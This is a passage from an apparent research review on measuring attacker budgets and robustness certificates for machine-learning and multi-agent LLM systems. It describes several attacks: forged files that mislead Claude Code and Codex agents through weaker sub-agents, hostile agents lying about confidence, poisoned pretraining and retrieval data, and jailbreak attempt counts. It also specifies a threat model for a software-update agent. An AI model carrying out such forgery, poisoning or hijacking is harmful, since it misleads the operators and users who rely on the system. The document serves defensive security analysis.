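An attacker may not need to control any agent. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged files among genuine ones and asked two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 180 questions about fictional facts. In each tool, a strong main agent either read the files itself or delegated the reading to another agent. The table shows how often the system adopted the forged answer. The "annotation" attack used a note in which a supposed senior archivist corrected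 the genuine record, and the "combined" attack used five forged documents.

| Tool and forgery | Main agent reads | Weaker agent alone | Main agent delegates to weaker one | Main agent delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 0.6% | 12% | 11% | 0% |
| Codex, annotation | 0% | 32% | 24% | 0.6% |
| Claude Code, combined | 0.6% | 76% | 42% | 0% |

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety is close to that of its weakest reader. The first two rows fit this well, but in the third the system did much better than the weaker agent alone. The systems also failed on different facts than their weaker agents did alone. Of the 22 facts on which the annotation fooled Claude Code's weaker agent alone, only five fooled the whole system. The strong agent was sometimes fooled too. When Codex's main agent read the files itself, it adopted another forgery, a notice of correction,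 in 172 of 180 cases.

Part of the problem was that the weaker agent often left evidence of forgery out of its reports. The forged files lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In the combined attack, Claude Code's main agent noticed the missing line in all 180 cases when it read the files itself, but the weaker agent reported it in only 96. The main agent adopted the forged answer in 22 per cent of those 96 cases and in 64 per cent of the other 84.

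In a separate simulation, an attacker misled one agent, which then reported to a second agent that had not seen the source. Five models tested as the second agent repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases, but made no mistakes in 780 cases where they also received the source. Even a strong final agent could not reliably correct a bad report when it had no other evidence.

The forged-file attack uses no hostile agents, so a budget that counts hostile agents puts it at zero. A more useful budget would specify which files the attacker can write and how many agents read them independently before the system acts.

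### Copies that fail together

Limiting the number of bad agents is most useful if corrupting each one takes separate effort. Suppose a misleading message fools any one agent 10 per cent of the time. It fools a majority of seven agents about 0.3 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but it fools all seven 10 per cent of the time if they are copies that always fail together. Real copies fall in between because their outputs vary at random.

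Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

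Mixing developers helps only a little. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Models from different developers can also be near-copies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

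For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with ρ = 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. Three people with ρ = 0.2 are worth 2.1.

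These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and attacks might follow a different pattern. Wang and Mannby's simulations provide more direct evidence. In them, a forged document changed the answers of each of eight models from three developers at least 84 per cent of the time. The rate was 99 or 100 per cent for three of the models, so a vote among those three would probably have failed almost every time.

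Correlated errors also weaken a common argument for voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as accidental rather than hostile, which lowers the team size needed to tolerate f faulty members from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1. But this protects the team only if no more than f members are wrong at once, and correlated errors make it more likely that the number will exceed f. The number of bad agents can also grow during a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical guarantees assume a fixed number, whereas one compromised agent may infect others. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that poisoned shared memory can do harm later and is hard to undo.

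### Weighting, scoring and filtering

Zheng and colleagues proposed giving more weight to confident agents. In one version, each agent reports its own confidence, which a hostile agent can exploit by lying. Lee and colleagues tested this with four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one that always reported full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with all the agents connected to each other, average accuracy fell from 69 to 14 per cent.

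In Self-Anchored Consensus, the paper's own method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. Average accuracy in the same test stayed at 69.5 per cent. On competition mathematics, with three hostile agents out of seven, the four honest agents' accuracy fell from 100 to 93 per cent. Under confidence weighting, it fell to 10 per cent. Three in seven exceeds the classical limit, but the method doesn't require the agents to agree, and they can check a mathematical answer for themselves.

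Lee and colleagues prove that no answer a reliable agent keeps scores lower than the worst answer from any reliable agent. If a hostile answer below that level survived, the agent would have discarded F answers with lower scores. Those would all be hostile too, so the agent would have at least F + 1 hostile neighbours, exceeding the budget of F. The guarantee concerns only scores, and a persuasive wrong answer can score well. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake itself. Lee and colleagues also tested only one kind of attacker, in teams of seven and nine.

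Other systems have a leader propose an answer for the rest to approve, so a hostile leader can cause long delays. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system without a leader. Several agents write answers, and others score each answer on five criteria. The system combines each answer's scores with a geometric median and picks the answer with the highest combined score. It answered 71 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two simulated voting schemes. In the simulation, the leader's answer was always a middling one, which probably favours the new method.

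The geometric median keeps the combined scores from moving arbitrarily far as long as most evaluators are honest, but the best answer can still lose. In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a right answer with up to six hostile evaluators, but chose the attacker's answer with seven. The threshold breakdown point for the choice was therefore at most 7/15, below the classical 8/15. The honest evaluators' scores differed across the five criteria, so they probably pulled the median in slightly different directions, while the hostile evaluators all pulled it the same way. Judging by the published scores, using the ordinary median of each answer's total score would still have picked a right answer with seven hostile evaluators.

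Wolf and colleagues tried filtering the second layer's answers before the final agent reads them. Their program sorts the answers into two groups by similarity and drops the smaller group. In the reading test with the divided story, filtering raised accuracy under attack from 44 to 82 per cent, and on the general questions it restored the whole gain from the mixture. Both results were measured against a single deceptive agent, and neither is backed by a proof. With only three answers to sort, two hostile agents that wrote similar answers could make the filter drop the honest one.

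## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to write a budget

The same few terms can describe an attack on a picture, a leaderboard or a team of agents. The last two columns of the table give strong published attacks and the best published proofs.

| Item | Total | Change | Failure | Attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour value in a picture | 3,072 values | all move by up to 8/255 | wrong label | leaves the best listed classifier 75% accurate | covers all changes below a computed ℓ2 length |
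| Whole prompt | 1 prompt | written from scratch | harmful answer | 484 attempts per request break 95% of requests | none |
| Leaderboard vote | 57,477 votes | removed | new leader | 2 votes | none |
| Training image | 1,800 images | altered invisibly | one chosen answer flips | 1 image, for 57% of answers | none reported |
| Pretraining document | all documents | added | gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | none for a single large model |
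| Fine-tuning example | 50,000 examples | added or removed | wrong tool call | none reported | 249 changes or more for half the requests |
| Federated worker | all workers | sends false gradients | unlimited error | 1 in 6, if honest workers differ strongly | slightly smaller shares |
| Retrieved passage | 5 or 10 passages read | added | wrong answer | 1 of 5, for about half the questions | 1 of 10, for 29–37% of questions |
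| Agent in a team | 7 agents | replaced | team no better than one model | 1 agent | none for correct answers |

The attack and the certificate in the same table row often apply to different systems, so the difference between them means little. For example, the retrieval attack worked on a system with no defence, while the certificate covers a system that reads each passage separately. Federated learning is closest to a settled answer, because known methods tolerate almost as large a share of hostile workers as any method could.

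### An attack and a proof bound the same number

Let k be the smallest number of corrupted items that makes a particular system fail. An attack that succeeds by corrupting m items proves that k is at most m. A certificate that the system withstands any c corrupted items proves that k is at least c + 1. The median of nine numbers provably withstands any four replacements, and an attack succeeds with five, so k is exactly 5.

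Most systems leave a gap between the number of changes a certificate covers and the number a known attack needs. For example, in the vote among 100 models trained on separate shards, the leading answer wins by 60 to 25 and the certificate covers 17 planted examples. The proof assumes that one example is enough to control a model. Suppose testers find that they need 20 examples to control each model, and that they can choose which shard each example lands in. They need to change 18 votes, so their attack takes 360 examples, and k is between 18 and 360.

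Publishing both figures keeps readers from judging the system fragile from the 17 alone or safe from the 360 alone. It also shows what research could narrow the gap. An attack that controlled a model with five examples would lower the upper figure to 90, and a better proof about the individual models would raise the lower one.

A benchmark contains many questions, each with its own k. With one planted passage, RobustRAG's keyword method using Mistral had certificates for 38 of 100 news questions, and it answered 71 correctly without an attack. If the certificates are sound, an attacker with one passage can't change those 38 answers, and 29 answers are wrong even without an attack. That leaves about 33 questions that a stronger attack or a better proof could settle.

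Privacy researchers already combine the two kinds of evidence. Differential privacy puts a proven limit on how much a model's output can reveal about any one person's record. In a privacy audit, testers plant recognisable fake records in the training data and measure how well an attacker can detect them. The proof gives an upper limit on the leak, and the audit gives a lower limit. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recommends audits alongside proofs because the proven limits are often loose. The 2020 US census, for example, used a privacy parameter of 19.61. Under the simplest definition, this lets one person's record change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^19.61, or about 330 million. That limit guarantees almost nothing by itself, so an audit is needed to check whether the real leak is close to it.

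### Where proofs come from

All the certificates in the table depend on combining many separate parts with a rule that limits each part's effect. A planted fine-tuning example can change at most one of 500 votes, and a planted passage can add at most 1 to a word's total. In randomized smoothing, the parts are noisy copies of one picture.

A single model trained on everything has no such rule. Each document can adjust any of the parameters, and nobody has a useful limit on how far 250 documents can move an answer. According to NIST, designers in modern cryptography can often prove a method secure under stated conditions, but widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs.

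Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a single network against false labels, but its prediction was a weighted sum of the labels, so the model already contained the separate parts. Ordinary language models don't have this structure, so developers have to create the parts themselves.

### Choosing a budget

An attacker's budget can usefully be stated as a share of the sources when hostile sources compete with honest ones that know the answer. The total should include only sources that bear on the question. NIST describes attacks on a subgroup of the data, such as customers of a certain age, in which the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of the subgroup. Suppose a million records include 2,000 customers over 80, and the attacker needs one poisoned record for every two in that group. The attack takes 1,000 records, half the size of the subgroup but only 0.1 per cent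 of the dataset. A developer who tested the model against random errors in 0.1 per cent of the data would probably miss the danger.

Counts are better when an attack's success doesn't depend on the total number of items, as with a backdoor whose trigger appears in no clean document. They also suit attackers who have to make or buy each item separately.

Norm balls suit small changes to a single input with a clear original, such as a photograph or a recording. Edit distance serves the same purpose for text and program files. But a tester who uses either should check that the limit matches what the attacker wants to preserve. For example, a malware writer needs the file to keep working, and changing one instruction might break it while adding a thousand might not.

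Influence functions are a way to look for weak points, such as the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, using little compute. An influence estimate is not proof of a weak point until someone confirms it by refitting or retraining the model.

None of these budgets fits an attacker who writes the whole input. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers could set artificial limits for jailbreaks, such as a fixed number of words placed before a request, but have mostly chosen to study unlimited attackers. Such limits would allow fair comparisons between defences, as the 8/255 limit does for images, but real users can type what they like. With real users, a developer can instead count attempts, or limit the harm the system can do after an attack succeeds.

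### A full specification for one agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to keep its software up to date. When someone discovers a security flaw in a program, the agent reads ten sources to find out which version fixes it, then calls a tool that installs that version. The sources come from a fixed list that includes the manufacturer's site, security databases and user forums.

Some of these sources may contain false information or instructions meant to hijack the agent. For systems like this, NIST suggests assuming that such attacks will sometimes succeed. It also suggests giving models that read untrusted text few permissions and a narrow way to pass on results. Here, a separate model reads each source and can return only a version number or "don't know". An ordinary program counts the answers and installs the version with the most votes if it has at least four votes and no tie. Otherwise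 the program asks a person.

| Part of the threat model | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | get the agent to install a version that doesn't fix the flaw, or to make any other unauthorised tool call |
| Item | one source, including every page its owner controls |
| Total | the ten sources on the list |
| Permitted change | replace all the text of up to two sources |
| Placement | any two sources, in any order; not the list, the counting program or the tool's replies |
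| Knowledge | the models, their instructions, the code and the text of the other eight sources |
| Attempts | up to 100 versions of the planted text per task |
| Failure line | a single wrong installation or unauthorised call |
| Test | attacks on all 45 pairs of sources, for each of 200 past flaws |

The counting rule requires four votes for an installation, and two hostile sources control two, so at least two honest sources must have produced the same answer. Unlike RobustRAG's certificates, this guarantee holds for every question the agent faces. It does not ensure that the honest sources are right or that the models read them correctly.

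For a particular flaw, the company can work out exactly how many sources an attacker needs. Suppose seven sources name the right version, one names an outdated version, and two don't know. The attacker's best plan is to take over sources that give the right answer and make them name the outdated version too.

| Hostile sources | Votes for the right version | Votes for the outdated version | Result |
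|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | right version installed |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | agent asks a person |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | outdated version installed |

The threshold breakdown point is therefore 3/10 for blocking an automatic update and 4/10 for installing the wrong version. The two failures need separate lines in the budget because a delay harms the company much less than a bad installation.

The attacks are still necessary because the proof covers only the design, and the programmers may have made mistakes in implementing it. For example, a planted instruction might reach the other models through a shared log file. If the attacks fail on all 200 flaws, and these are a random sample, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the same attacks would succeed on fewer than about 1.5 per cent of similar flaws. The 9,000 combinations of flaws and pairs don't justify a much smaller figure, because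 attacks on combinations that involve the same flaw are likely to succeed or fail together.

People should write some of the planted text, because Rando and colleagues report that human attackers still find worse failures than automated searches. The tool's records show whether an attack succeeded, so the test doesn't need a language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can get a perfect score by filtering its output with the same model the testers use as the judge.

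A company could instead give all ten sources to one model that also calls the tool. The threat model would be the same, but the guarantee would no longer hold. One successful attack through one source would show that the breakdown point is at most 1/10. This is a realistic worry, since NIST cites an attack called Phantom in which a single poisoned document in a retrieval system was enough to achieve several goals.

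Test results also go out of date. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so the testers should record the model version and repeat the attacks after each change. NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The counting guarantee lasts longer than the test results because it depends on the program that counts the votes, not on the models that read the sources.

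### Items with different prices

A count of corrupted items doesn't reflect how hard each one is to corrupt. Editing a forum post is easy, while breaking into the manufacturer's site may take months, yet each counts as one source in ten.

The company can answer this by estimating what it would cost to corrupt each source and finding the cheapest set whose corruption causes a failure. Suppose three forums, all of which name the right version, cost $50 each to corrupt, and every other source costs at least $5,000. The attacker needs four sources, so the cheapest attack costs 3 × $50 + $5,000 = $5,150. If the company replaces one forum with an equally accurate source that costs $5,000 to corrupt, the cheapest attack costs $10,100. The breakdown point is 4/10 in both cases, so it does not show the improvement.

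The risk of getting caught can be part of the price. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, study attackers who repeatedly submit altered pictures to a filter for explicit images. Each picture that the filter flags costs more than one that it passes, so the total is

cost = (flagged pictures) × c + (other pictures)

where c is the price of a flagged picture relative to an ordinary one. Their example is the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after roughly five to ten violations. Assume the limit is ten, and the attacker opens a new account instead of waiting a day. A flagged post then uses up a tenth of an account and an ordinary one 1/2,400, so c is 240. An attack designed to avoid flags might need 100 flagged posts and a million ordinary ones. Its total cost is 100 × 240 + 1,000,000 = 1,024,000 ordinary posts,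 or about 427 accounts. Someone who counted only the flagged posts would estimate ten.

Prices are harder to use when they depend on how many items the attacker corrupts. Fake accounts may be cheaper in bulk. Poisoned training examples may get more expensive as their number grows because, as NIST notes, filters work better when the poison is a large share of the data. Prices are also estimates that a new tool could suddenly make obsolete, so a specification should give the number of corrupted items as well as their cost.

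### Items that fail together

The agent's guarantee assumes that corrupting one source does not affect the others. Suppose three of the sites that name the right version republish the same news feed. An attacker who corrupts the feed gets three votes and needs only one more source to have a malicious version installed, by four votes to three. The shared feed reduces the number of independent items from ten to eight, and the number an attacker must corrupt to cause a wrong installation from four to two.

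The risk can change much more than the count does. If each of ten independent sources has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance that four or more are hostile is about 2 in a million. With the shared feed, the chance that the feed and at least one other source are hostile is 0.01 × (1 − 0.99⁷), or about 7 in 10,000, which is roughly 340 times higher.

The remedy is to define the item as whatever a single act of corruption controls, such as a feed, an owner or a base model. This is often difficult because, as Rando and colleagues observe, the training data of large models has no clear boundaries between items. A model could learn the plot of a Harry Potter novel from encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan discussions without being trained on the book. Similarly, a false claim may spread from one planted page to many pages the attacker never touched, and counting pages would then overstate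 the attacker's effort.

Defences can share weaknesses too. A company might add a second model to check the first one's output, but NIST warns that such detectors may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. If nobody knows how closely the parts are linked, the company could calculate the guarantee twice, once for the items as listed and once for the most pessimistic plausible grouping.

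### Are worst-case figures too pessimistic?

Real attackers rarely know everything about a system or choose the best possible attack. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, not the optimised changes that researchers study.

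Protecting against the worst case can also be expensive. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. They define a company's exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, so defending against a severe but very unlikely attack may not be worth the expense.

The field's history is a good reason not to rely on milder tests, however. NIST cites work in which researchers broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one. The defences had looked strong because the original tests used weaker attacks. A worst-case figure doesn't require guessing which attack will come next.

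Some of the pessimism comes from the choice of failure line, and the threshold breakdown point removes that part. Ke and Avella Medina introduced it because they considered the classical breakdown point too pessimistic. Their formula counts the changes needed to push a result up by a given amount and the changes needed to push it down by that amount, then uses the smaller count. Someone worried about only one direction can use the count for that direction. In the sample 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 17, 18, 19, 20, one replacement can raise the median by at least 2, but lowering it by 2 takes two replacements. The threshold breakdown point is therefore 1/9, but if only underestimates do harm, the relevant figure is 2/9.

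Ke and Avella Medina also treat the threshold breakdown point as an estimate that would change with a new sample. They repeatedly reweight the observations at random, recalculate the breakdown point, and use the spread of the results to get a confidence interval. They can do the same for the whole curve of damage against the number of corrupted items, up to half the data. Their proofs cover fairly simple statistics, not language models, but the idea would be useful for any benchmark with a limited number of questions.

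A worst-case count can also be used to estimate risk. Suppose a wrong installation would cost the software company $1 million. With ten independent sources and a 1 per cent chance that each is hostile, the expected loss is at most about $2 per update, so paying someone $50 to check each update would be a waste. With the shared feed, the expected loss could be as high as $680, so the check would be worth paying for. The probabilities are guesses, and a determined attacker would not choose sources at random, but the company couldn't make this calculation without knowing how many hostile sources it takes to cause a failure.

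### What official guidance specifies

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is meant to give standards writers and security teams a common vocabulary. It describes an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the results.

For generative AI, the taxonomy lists four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, access to submit queries, and control of resources the model will read, such as web pages. For models that only make predictions, it replaces control of resources with control of test inputs, and adds control of source code and a category for whether the attacker can change labels. The definitions specify the kind of access but not the amount. An attacker with control of training data controls "a subset of the training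 data", which could be five documents or half the dataset.

The numbers elsewhere in the taxonomy are research findings. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and that poisoning a language model may take a relatively small portion of its training data. Neither finding sets a limit that a tester could apply. Without such a limit, two companies could both claim to have tested against control of training data, even if one allowed 10 planted examples and the other 10,000.

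A taxonomy can reasonably leave out the amounts, since the right limit depends on the system. NIST similarly considers acceptable risk specific to each use. But a standard based on the taxonomy could require testers to state the amounts. They would give the number of examples controlled and the total for control of training data; the number of attempts for query access; the number of independent sources for control of resources; and a distance for control of test inputs. Control of the model is harder to limit, because someone with a copy can change all of it.

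NIST published a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026. Its summary again lists the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so readers can still propose that it state an amount for each capability.
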